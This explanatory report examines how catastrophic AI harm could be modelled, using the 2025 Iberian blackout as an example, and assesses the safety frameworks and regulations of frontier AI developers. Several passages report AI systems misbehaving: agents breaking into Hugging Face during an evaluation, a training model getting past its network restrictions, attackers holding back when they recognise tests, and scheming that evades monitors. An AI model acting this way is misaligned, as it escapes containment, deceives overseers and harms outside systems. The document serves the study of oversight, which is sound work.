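On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost all their mains electricity in a cascade that took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Grid operators usually plan for the loss of any single component, a rule called N-1. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that the combination of circumstances that day far exceeded what the rule covers. Voltage rose as generators disconnected one after another. Engineers had modelled this grid for decades, but such a sequence had never before contributed to a blackout in continental Europe, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

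AI could make such cascades more likely. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could disturb several parts of a network at once, which N-1 does not guard against. A small increase in the rate of spread can make a cascade much larger. If each failure causes *R* further failures on average, and *R* is below 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − *R*) failures, including the first. That is 5 failures when *R* is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95.

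How serious the failure becomes depends largely on how long recovery takes. Digital Substation reports that restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. According to Professional Security, an earlier edition of Britain's risk register allowed up to seven days. NESO, which operates the British electricity system, says a total shutdown has never occurred there, so nobody has carried out the full restoration plan. If a hospital's generators have fuel for three days, a 16-hour power cut may do it little harm, while a seven-day cut leaves it without power for four days.

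The simulation also has to combine processes that run at very different speeds. A cascade takes seconds, repairs take days, and the next AI model may be released before new defences are built. A simulation that advanced one day at a time would treat the whole cascade as a single event, but one that advanced one second at a time would need 604,800 steps to cover a week. Most current risk models avoid the problem by describing a likely attack against a fixed defence. Jackson and colleagues doubt that one representative attack can cover even a year, because attackers and defenders change their methods from month to month.

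### Deciding what counts as a catastrophe

The Iberian blackout cut power across Spain and Portugal, but most people had it back within a day. Whether it was a catastrophe depends on whether the definition is based on customers, hours, deaths or money. If modellers choose the definition after seeing the results, they can make the same runs look safe or dangerous.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the most extreme outcomes into human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent loss of human influence. Each requires an explanation of why recovery fails, and evidence for one step towards it is not evidence for the next. A simulation that ended when the power grid failed could not show whether any of the three would follow.

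### Which inputs matter most

A small model with invented numbers shows how the components combine. Each initial failure cuts off a district of 100,000 people and spreads to others at rate *R*. Harm begins when backup supplies run out after *b* days and ends when power returns after *T* days. With *f* initial failures per year, the expected harm is

*f* × 1/(1 − *R*) × 100,000 × (*T* − *b*) person-days a year, or zero if *T* is less than *b*.

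If *f* = 0.1, *R* = 0.8, *T* = 5 and *b* = 3, this comes to 100,000 person-days. The table changes one input at a time:

| Input | Change | Expected harm, in person-days | What data exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial failures per year (*f*) | 0.1 to 0.12 | 120,000 | AI tests inform the chance of success, not the number of attempts |
| Rate of spread (*R*) | 0.8 to 0.95 | 400,000 | Good models of grids, few of grids together with the services that need them |
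| Days until power returns (*T*) | 5 to 7 | 200,000 | Foreign blackouts and British plans |
| Days of backup (*b*) | 3 to 1 | 200,000 | Individual operators know their own supplies |

Changing the last three inputs together multiplies the harm by 12. Capability evaluations are mostly relevant to the first input, though a capable AI system might also affect the others, for instance by causing several failures at once or interfering with repairs.

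Even *f* is largely a matter of judgement. The Record reported that an earlier edition of the British register gave the failure of the transmission system a 1–5% chance. The Cabinet Office's *Failure of the National Electricity Transmission System (NETS)* refers to similar events abroad, since Britain has never had one. There are no data on how often a highly capable AI system would try to cause a power cut by itself, or how well it could obstruct the repairs.

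Modellers who lack data on damage often have to invent a distribution. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026) models cyberattacks on infrastructure, whose victims are reluctant to reveal how much harm they suffered. It therefore draws the losses from half-normal distributions, which look like the right-hand side of a bell curve. The paper describes these as heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are fairly common. But in an ordinary half-normal distribution, a loss of more than five times the scale parameter happens less than once in a million draws, so choosing one can mean that a simulation almost never produces a catastrophe.

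### Forms the simulation could take

Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on which kind of model suits which AI risk. Four possibilities differ mainly in how they treat reactions:

| Form | How it would represent the power cut | Can people and systems react to one another? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static tree | Branches from the first fault to a blackout | No | Assumes a fixed defence |
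| Bayesian network | Chances that depend on faults, staffing and defences | Only with an extension | Needs many probabilities |
| Agent-based model | Attackers, engineers and households that follow rules | Yes | Depends on the rules the modeller wrote |
| Simulation with AI players | AI systems that choose what each actor does | Yes | Hard to explain or to compare with real people |

The usual way to add feedback to a Bayesian network is to repeat the network for each period, such as a week, with arrows from one week's factors to the next week's. Ten factors then become 520 over a year, and somebody has to estimate how each week's factors affect those of the next.

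An agent-based model handles feedback more naturally because each actor responds to what the others have done. Jackson and colleagues mention it as an option but warn that adding reactions greatly increases the number of uncertain inputs. The alternative is to keep the models static and replace them often, but workshop participants doubted that the field has the resources to do this.

### Simulated societies of AI agents

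The most developed recent example is *WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026), which simulates societies of 100 to 2,000 agents that exchange messages and trade in a shared financial market for 30 days. Their trades move prices, which then influence their later trades. Most agents follow fixed rules for one of five types of investor, such as cautious or trend-following, and a language model controls a few. In the main scenario, harmful agents run a pump-and-dump scheme, in which they talk up an asset and then sell it.

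A run counts as a collapse if, on any day, the harmful messages have spread widely and either prices are severely distorted or the market is so short of liquidity that trading becomes difficult. The researchers set a cutoff for each of these conditions in advance. The critical share of harmful agents, at which the chance of collapse reached 50%, was 4.7% in societies of 100 agents (about 5 agents) and 2.2% in societies of 2,000 (44 agents). Over this range, the critical share was roughly proportional to *N*^−0.22, where *N* is the number of agents.

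How widely messages spread mattered more than how readily agents followed the crowd. Doubling the average number of connections per agent lowered the critical share by 1.7 percentage points, while making agents more conformist had no clear effect. Testing agents individually would not reveal either result.

The critical share also fell as size increased when the team substituted five other language models, and when it used no language models. So the finding does not depend on one model's quirks. But it may come mostly from the rules the researchers wrote, and be weak evidence of what AI agents would choose to do. Two of three other types of market manipulation also produced sudden collapses, while the third never came close to one.

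All these checks compare versions of the simulation with each other, not with a real market. Zhang and colleagues say their cutoffs are not meant as real-world limits. Extending their curve to a million agents would put the critical number at about 5,500, but nothing in the experiment shows that the curve continues that far.

Other groups have used smaller simulations to isolate causes. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers 15 scenarios, including one in which agents compete for limited resources. The researchers kept the agents' instructions and goals the same and changed only how they interacted, such as who could communicate with whom. They ran each version several times and judged the outcome by a measure they fixed beforehand. This is good evidence about what causes a failure inside the scenario, but much weaker evidence about how often that failure would occur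 in a society. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), which places extremist agents in simulated populations, warns against reading such results as direct evidence about human societies.

### Comparing a simulation with the world

One of the more demanding checks is in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), which used AI agents to simulate the technology forum of Voat, a defunct website similar to Reddit. It compared the simulation with 30 separate 30-day periods on the real forum, including how active users were, who interacted with whom, how hostile the posts were and what they discussed. Checking the overall structure matters because agents can hold realistic conversations while the forum as a whole develops unrealistically. An equally good test of the power-cut simulation would require records of about 30 national blackouts.

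A weaker test is whether a simulation reproduces general patterns. *AIvilization v0* (2026) compares its artificial economy with known features of real markets, such as the tendency of large price swings to cluster. A simulation that failed this test would be suspect, but one that passed could still be wrong about a crisis, because many mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) calls validation the central problem for models of this kind, and says language models may make it worse because they are opaque and their output varies from run to run. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) warns that simulations could become "persuasive narratives rather than scientific instruments", and recommends checking a simulation's mechanisms as well as its overall resemblance to people. For the power cut, that could mean comparing simulated repair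 times with those after regional storms, or testing a water company's backup supplies in a drill. Such checks would improve parts of the simulation, but a national failure might still behave differently from a regional one.

### Several imperfect models

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop largely agreed that the field will need several models. Different questions call for different designs. A model that shows whether risk has crossed a limit may be poor at showing which safeguard would reduce it most. Comparing models also shows how much the answer depends on each one's assumptions. Agreement between them raises confidence in the result, and if they disagree, the modellers can look for the assumption responsible.

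Climate scientists and epidemiologists already combine models in this way. One method, Bayesian model averaging, gives more weight to models that are more likely to predict well. In weather forecasting, it has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges than a simple collection of forecasts. Jackson and colleagues add that models may be useful even when their totals differ. Two models of the power cut might give damage estimates that differ tenfold, but both might show that extra hospital fuel prevents more harm than better monitoring.

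The comparison with weather is only partly reassuring, because forecasters learn every day which models were right. Models of an AI catastrophe have no such record, so their weights would depend on judgement. Models can also agree because they share a mistake. If each of ten models has an error with standard deviation σ, and the correlation between any two errors is *r*, the average of the models has an error of

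σ√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/10).

Averaging ten models reduces the error to 32% of σ if their errors are independent, but only to 74% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, averaging a hundred models would reduce it to 71%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* describes the same problem in AI systems that monitor other AI systems, since monitors built on the same underlying model share its blind spots.

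In the power-cut example, if ten teams all assume that repair crews can phone one another, their models could agree closely on the recovery time and all be wrong. An ensemble is more informative if the teams work separately, use different kinds of data, and run their simulated people on different language models.

### Strategies the modeller would not think of

Attackers in an agent-based model can choose only from the actions that the modeller has programmed. Suppose the modeller includes a set of strategies *M*, while a real AI system could find a larger set *M*′ that contains all of *M*. If *h*(*s*) is the harm from strategy *s*, and the defences are the same in both cases, then

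max of *h*(*s*) over *M* ≤ max of *h*(*s*) over *M*′.

The worst case in the simulation is therefore a lower bound on the real one, and running the simulation more often does not help. Similarly, a weak chess player can be confident of losing to a champion but cannot predict the champion's moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the champion. Chess at least has fixed rules, whereas someone modelling a power cut may not even know which actions are possible.

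Researchers could instead give a capable AI attacker a rich environment and let it search for strategies itself. They already do this on a small scale with simulated computer networks. If the networks contain real software, the attacker may find flaws the testers did not know about. People are much harder to simulate. If the attack depends on deceiving an engineer in a control room, another AI system would probably have to play the engineer. The attacker might then succeed by exploiting a weakness that no human engineer has, or fail where a human would have believed it.

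Such a test can also use only the strongest attacker available today, while the safety case may have to cover next year's. An attacker that recognises the simulation may hold back. The test itself can be dangerous. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, for example, began with agents in a cyber evaluation. The approach is worth using because it will probably find many strategies that a modeller would miss, but failing to find a strategy does not show that none exists.

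### Why physicists did not have to simulate the world

Another response is to look for a limit that holds whatever the attacker does. In 1942, scientists working on what became the Manhattan Project asked whether an atomic explosion could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that it could not, and the first bomb test went ahead three years later. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, an opinion piece from September 2026, recommends the same approach to claims about AI catastrophes.

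Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report that the Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences dates to April 1946, nine months after the test. It compares two rates:

1. In very hot air, nitrogen nuclei collide and react, which releases energy and heats the air further.
2. The electrons in the hot air give off radiation, which escapes and cools it.
3. If the air loses energy faster than it gains it at every temperature, the reaction dies out wherever it starts.

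The physicists had no measurements of how readily two nitrogen nuclei react, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. In one version of the calculation, they assumed that every direct hit between nuclei caused a reaction. Even so, the energy losses "always overcompensate the gains due to the reactions", according to the abstract reproduced in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, stayed above 1, though it fell below 3 near the highest temperatures they considered. A much larger explosion would not bring the ratio down to 1, because the radiation would collide with electrons on its way out and carry off even more energy.

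This argument did not require a list of bomb designs or of people who might use them, because the same energy balance applies to every bomb that heats the air, including ones nobody had invented yet.

The report is more cautious than its reputation suggests. It concludes that a spreading reaction would be "unreasonable to expect", but mentions a remote possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and recommends further work because the argument was complex and its experimental basis was poor. It adds that the shock and radioactive contamination from a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still be catastrophic worldwide. The calculation therefore gave a strong bound on one pathway but did not cover everything a large bomb might do.

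### What could serve as a bound for AI

AI as a whole has nothing comparable to the energy balance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines a gap, *G* = *C*_AI − *C*_control, between what AI systems can do and society's capacity to control them. This slightly resembles the physicists' comparison of gains and losses, but the paper acknowledges that neither quantity has an agreed unit. No known law limits how persuasive a message can be or how many undiscovered flaws a power company's software contains.

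Some narrower limits do hold whatever strategy an AI system chooses:

- **Computing power.** If the available chips can run at most 10,000 copies of a system, no plan can use 10,001 at once. But a more efficient version of the system would raise the limit, and it does not restrict what each copy can do.
- **Data transfer.** A model that takes up a terabyte needs 1,000 days to leave through a connection that physically carries only a gigabyte a day. Compressing it to a tenth of its size would cut that to 100 days, and someone who carried out a disk would avoid the limit entirely.
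- **Physical controls.** If only a person on site can operate a switch, no electronic command can operate it, although an AI system might persuade that person to do so.
- **Independent supplies.** A hospital with its own generator and ten days of fuel can keep its lights on for ten days, however the grid failed.

Touzet and colleagues want researchers to develop provably safe AI systems, which could in principle add stronger limits. The limits in the list depend on hardware and materials that engineers can inspect. Each blocks one route to harm or caps one kind of damage, so a safety case that combined them would still have to show that they cover every important route.

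The last kind is the most useful for the power cut, because it doesn't require predicting what the attacker will do. An engineer can measure the fuel, run the generator under full load, and check that nobody can shut it down from the network the attacker might control.

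## What developers and regulators accept in place of a harm model

Nobody can yet show that an AI catastrophe is unlikely by simulating one or by identifying a limit that applies to every route to it. Developers still train and release models, and laws on frontier AI are already in force. Developers and regulators therefore rely on substitutes for a harm model, such as a duty to use the best available methods, descriptions of dangerous abilities, evidence about how a model behaves in training, and the judgement of senior staff.

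### "State of the art" in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. They can do this by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025. Independent experts led the nine months of work on its safety chapter, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

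A company that signs this chapter commits to a framework for ensuring that the systemic risks from its models "are acceptable" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the company has to model the risks, use the results to design its evaluations, and eventually estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk. As written, these commitments come close to requiring a harm model.

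Measure 3.3 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls for "state of the art" risk modelling but does not prescribe a method. The chapter's general principles allow a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. An inability argument could qualify if a company could show that every route to the harm requires something its model cannot do.

A standard that rises with the field makes sense when the field is so young, but it also allows a company to comply with very uncertain models if nobody has better ones. For ransomware against smaller firms, the estimates for 2025 systems ranged from $9 million to $1.7 billion a year. A company that used the same method could reasonably claim that its work was state of the art and still be unable to say whether the damage was acceptable. Most published quantitative models concern cyberattacks, so a company has little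 to compare its work with for other risks.

The Code also requires evaluations by independent outsiders, unless a company cannot find a qualified evaluator or its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores. If the judgement about the first model was wrong, the company may repeat the mistake with the second without any outsider testing that model.

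The public sees only part of this work. METR (2025), which published an example framework that follows the Code, notes that the framework must include a "high-level description" of the company's processes. A reader can learn from it that a company models risks, but not necessarily what the models contain.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to a model or have a model recalled, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). By the end of November, no regulator appeared to have ruled publicly on whether a company's risk model was adequate, so companies still had to decide for themselves what "state of the art" meant.

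### California's definition of catastrophe

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the website TensorFeed. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk.

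The law defines that risk by its outcome, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. To know whether a model could contribute to such an incident, a developer would have to trace the causal chain all the way to the harm. But the law mainly requires the developer to describe how it handles the risk and then do what it described. The developer doesn't have to prove that the risk is below some number.

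Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is less than half an hour's revenue. Companies also write their own frameworks, and a vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one.

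The words "single incident" exclude some large harms. If ransomware gangs used an AI model to attack 1,250 firms, and each attack cost $800,000, the total would be $1 billion, but none of the attacks would be a catastrophe under the law. A gradual loss of human influence would not count either, unless it led to a particular disaster.

### What OpenAI offers as risk modelling

OpenAI wrote one document to satisfy both laws. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and that it is still in the early stages for harmful manipulation. The sections on risk assessment do not give any of these estimates. They do describe tiers of capability, of which the higher ones are the most important for deployment:

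| Area | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | What the tier leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Removes obstacles that keep small groups from attacking on a larger scale | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself | How many groups would attack, and what each attack would cost |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices meaningful help to make a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021 | Helps an expert develop a dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process through connected equipment | Who would want to use the weapon, and how many people it would reach |
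| Loss of control | Matches experts on long tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms experts on most complex projects and may evade control without anyone being able to tell | What the model would do, and to whom |

Developers and regulators accept the tiers in place of a harm model. The tiers are more informative than a benchmark score because their definitions mention users and targets. But a model stays in the same tier whether ten groups or ten thousand have access to it.

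OpenAI places a model in a tier by running proxy evaluations, consulting experts and making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. It treats the result of one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not rule that out. This is sensible because it is hard to prove that a model can't do something, but it determines only which safeguards the model needs. OpenAI must still judge whether the risk that remains with those safeguards in place is acceptable.

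OpenAI says it writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate those reasons. This is useful even without a harm model. For example, if the justification assumes that no open model has a similar ability, staff know to reopen the decision when such a model appears.

OpenAI's older policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), refers more directly to routes to harm. It defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open up unprecedented pathways. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Slow harms can qualify if they are irreversible, but those that nobody knows how to measure, such as a gradual loss of influence, may fail the measurability requirement.

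Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and without a harm model, these people largely decide what is sufficient.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

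Anthropic's 2025 safety plan, as quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), required a written "affirmative case" that identifies the "most immediate and relevant" risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Listing the most relevant risks is easier than listing all the important ones, because the company doesn't have to show that its list is complete.

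In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy moved the company towards periodic Risk Reports. Unlike a one-off decision about a threshold, these reports let readers follow the reasoning and see whether it changes. In the August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic claims that its models lack strong covert capabilities. This is reassuring only if the serious routes to harm require such capabilities, so the argument also depends on the report's claim about threat modelling.

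Anthropic uses its claim about threat modelling in place of a harm model. If the company has overlooked a way for an openly misbehaving model to do great damage, better evidence about covert capabilities will not help. The report gives the threat modelling claim much less space, probably because evidence about a model is easier to collect than evidence about the world.

When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans*. As at the other two companies, insiders ultimately decide whether the response is enough.

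### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks that 12 companies had published by 2025. They used 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice of any of the 12 on every criterion:

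| Dimension | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The four ceilings average 54%, which matches the overall ceiling and suggests that the four dimensions have equal weight. Risk modelling is one of three parts of risk identification, along with classifying known risks and searching for unknown ones. If the weights are equal, risk modelling directly accounts for less than a quarter of the total score, though it also affects how a company should set its thresholds.

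The study recommends that companies pair each measure of risk with a measure of control. For example, if a model passes a certain test on dangerous biology, its safeguards must block 99.9% of harmful requests. The company should also use a risk model to show why 99.9% is enough. If users sent 10,000 harmful requests a year, ten would get through, and whether that is tolerable depends on who sent those ten and what they could do with the answers.

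Most companies lacked what they needed for such an explanation. All of them scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero for committing to look for unknown risks. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry if companies weakened their safeguards together.

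Governance had the highest ceiling, perhaps because companies can copy practices such as risk officers and audits from other industries. Risk analysis had the lowest, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that it may need practices that researchers are still developing. That would excuse poor risk estimates, but it is a much weaker excuse for not stating how much risk is acceptable.

The scores reflect only what companies have promised in public, and a company may do more or less than that. The researchers checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, so a company could earn credit for promising to model risks and then model them badly. Scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark came from an earlier proposal whose lead author helped write the study. The researchers did publish a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. The scores cover the frameworks of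 2025, not the version that Anthropic introduced in February 2026.

### A safety case for each training run

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was tightening its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company stressed this was not simply a reaction to the breach. On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results.

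OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any such run with a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines amount to three claims:

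| Part of the case | What the training team has to argue | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Training is not teaching the model to misbehave | Reviews of the tasks and the grading, tests of behaviour, and checks for whether the model recognises tests |
| Containment | The model will stay inside its training environment | Attempts by other models and by staff to find gaps |
| Monitoring | Somebody will notice misbehaviour in time to stop it | How reliably monitors detect known kinds of misbehaviour, and how fast staff respond |

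Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the review process. A colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case looks for flaws in it and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Auditors should have enough access to check the evidence, and the company would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

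The separate vetoes are a strength because a single doubtful reviewer can stop a run that everyone else wants. But the reviewers all work for a company that loses money when training stops. In Mowshowitz's view, board members and technical staff should also have vetoes, so that the power is not confined to one level of management. OpenAI has shown some willingness to accept that loss. After a model in training got past its network restrictions on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

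These safety cases cover whether the model misbehaves, whether it escapes containment and whether anyone notices, but they don't estimate what it would do to a hospital or a power grid. This is partly justified for a training run, since a model that stays contained cannot directly harm outsiders. Containment blocks that harm just as the lack of a necessary ability would.

Containment still has to be more reliable when an escaped model could do more damage. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance per run that a model gets out and causes harm, the expected loss per run is $1,000 for a harm of $1 million and $1 billion for a harm of $1 trillion. The same containment would be far too weak in the second case. Mowshowitz would accept some expected interference with outside systems if OpenAI could easily pay for the damage and did, but he sees a possible catastrophe as a very different case.

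Two incidents in 2026 both count as failures of containment, but a safety case about behaviour alone provides no way to judge how much worse one was than the other. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into another company. In September, a model that got past restrictions used its access to query a public chatbot.

The guidelines also call for an account of the risks that remain after all the safeguards, under the heading "Residual risk completeness". Mowshowitz worries about the habit of listing risks and dealing with them one by one. He thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them fully, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

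### From training to release

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. OpenAI described the later stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026. A model moves from research to use by employees and then by the public, and needs a safety review to advance.

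In the research stage, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring because it cannot yet be sure how the model will behave. As the model gains access to more systems, the company relies more on alignment and on controls around the model. During internal use, it watches especially for attempts to bypass restrictions or send sensitive data where it shouldn't go, according to ITHome. Both are system behaviors rather than harms to people.

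At each stage, reviewers ask whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. Access is part of deployment, so the review covers capabilities and deployment, at least two of the six links from capabilities to damage. OpenAI assesses some of the other four (actors, targets, defences and damage) in its work on misuse, but the account of the stages does not explain how they affect the decision to advance. It says only that the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee "may" be involved.

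On 16 November, OpenAI had announced that four outside organisations would examine parts of this work. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, is sending a team of six for four months. It will assess whether a model could secretly work against its developers, which it calls subversion. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will test:

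- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

All four claims could be true of a model that helps a terrorist, because the model would be following its user's instructions and not subverting anything. METR's first assessment is similarly limited to misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce will come closest to checking for gaps, since it will see safety case documents and judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. But even alignment tests with perfect coverage would not measure how well hospitals are defended.

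The assessors also have less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expected its relationships with the assessors to deepen.

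Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. This is a significant gap because California's law depends on companies following the frameworks they publish.

### A threshold based on prediction

On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed another kind of threshold. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and would pass each successive limit only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards. OpenAI wants to base these limits mainly on perplexity, together with other evaluations.

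Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that gives each a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has published its own models' progress on it.

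A shared number based on perplexity has advantages over each company's holistic judgement. It would apply to abilities nobody has thought to test, and rivals could agree on it more easily than on a list of dangers. Companies would have to measure it on the same texts and count words in the same way, since both affect the result. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so perplexity might not reflect some of the progress most relevant to harm.

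OpenAI thinks a developer should mainly have to show monitorability to pass the first threshold, meaning that monitors can reliably detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability is again evidence about the system. Perplexity, much like the 10²⁶ operations in California's law, could indicate that a model is powerful enough to need scrutiny. But two copies of a model have the same perplexity even if one answers homework questions and the other runs a hospital network.

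## Whether a safety case can mean anything without a harm model

Capability tests, monitoring results and perplexity scores describe an AI system, but a catastrophe also depends on attackers, targets and defences. A sceptic could therefore argue that safety cases about catastrophes show nothing:

1. A safety case about catastrophe claims that the chance of large-scale harm is acceptably low.
2. Evidence about an AI system supports that claim only through a tested mapping from capabilities and deployments to harm.
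3. Nobody has such a mapping.
4. Therefore the evidence does not support the claim.

A harm model would supply the mapping. The conclusion follows from the three premises, so anyone who defends safety cases has to reject at least one of them.

As it stands, the argument is too broad, because it would also rule out confidence that a chess program will not cause a pandemic. Nobody has a tested mapping from chess programs to pandemics, but nobody needs one, because general knowledge is enough when a system is nowhere near dangerous. General knowledge helps much less with frontier models, whose developers treat some of them as able to help people make known weapons.

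### Making a smaller claim

A developer can avoid the argument by making no claim about catastrophe. OpenAI's safety cases for training runs, for example, concern whether a model misbehaves, escapes or goes unnoticed. Tests can support such claims directly, but someone still has to decide how much damage from a failure is tolerable.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that the model could not cause "severe harm" by scheming, but did not define the term. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the company had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. It is reasonable to give society that authority, but the reviewers had to choose a definition themselves before they could assess the claim.

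A developer can instead claim only that a system adds little to the risk from tools people already have. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes a reusable template for arguing about this marginal risk when there is no known right answer to compare with. The comparison is easiest if the new model is no better than an existing one at anything relevant, because the developer then doesn't need to know how abilities lead to harm. If the new model is better at something, the developer does need to know this to estimate how much harm the extra ability could do.

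A small marginal risk may also add to a total that is already too high, and small increases compound. If each new model raises the risk by 5% over the previous one, 20 releases multiply it by about 2.7, although every developer could truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

Smaller claims are still worth making because outsiders can check them. They become misleading when a company or regulator takes "adds little risk" to mean "safe".

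### Necessary conditions

A bottleneck argument rests on only one step, which every route to the catastrophe must include, so the premise that evidence works only through a full mapping is too strong.

The sceptic can reply that nobody can show a step is necessary without knowing all the routes to harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* calls it surprising that DeepMind claimed scheming could not cause harm without stealth and situational awareness, but did not prove that every risk pathway requires them. In its own example, the paper fills this gap by dividing the argument by risk pathway and adding controls, but this restores part of the harm model that the inability argument was supposed to avoid.

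DeepMind cited two sources for the claim that a scheming system needs at least basic situational awareness. The outside reviewers concluded that these sources show, at most, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, and do not show that severe harm is impossible below a particular level of awareness.

Some harms may not require any one particular ability. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer suggest that any one of three abilities could be enough to develop an engineered pathogen: deep practical knowledge of biology, a strong general ability to learn new skills, or very good long-term planning and delegation. A test for practical knowledge of biology would miss a system that was only good at planning and delegation.

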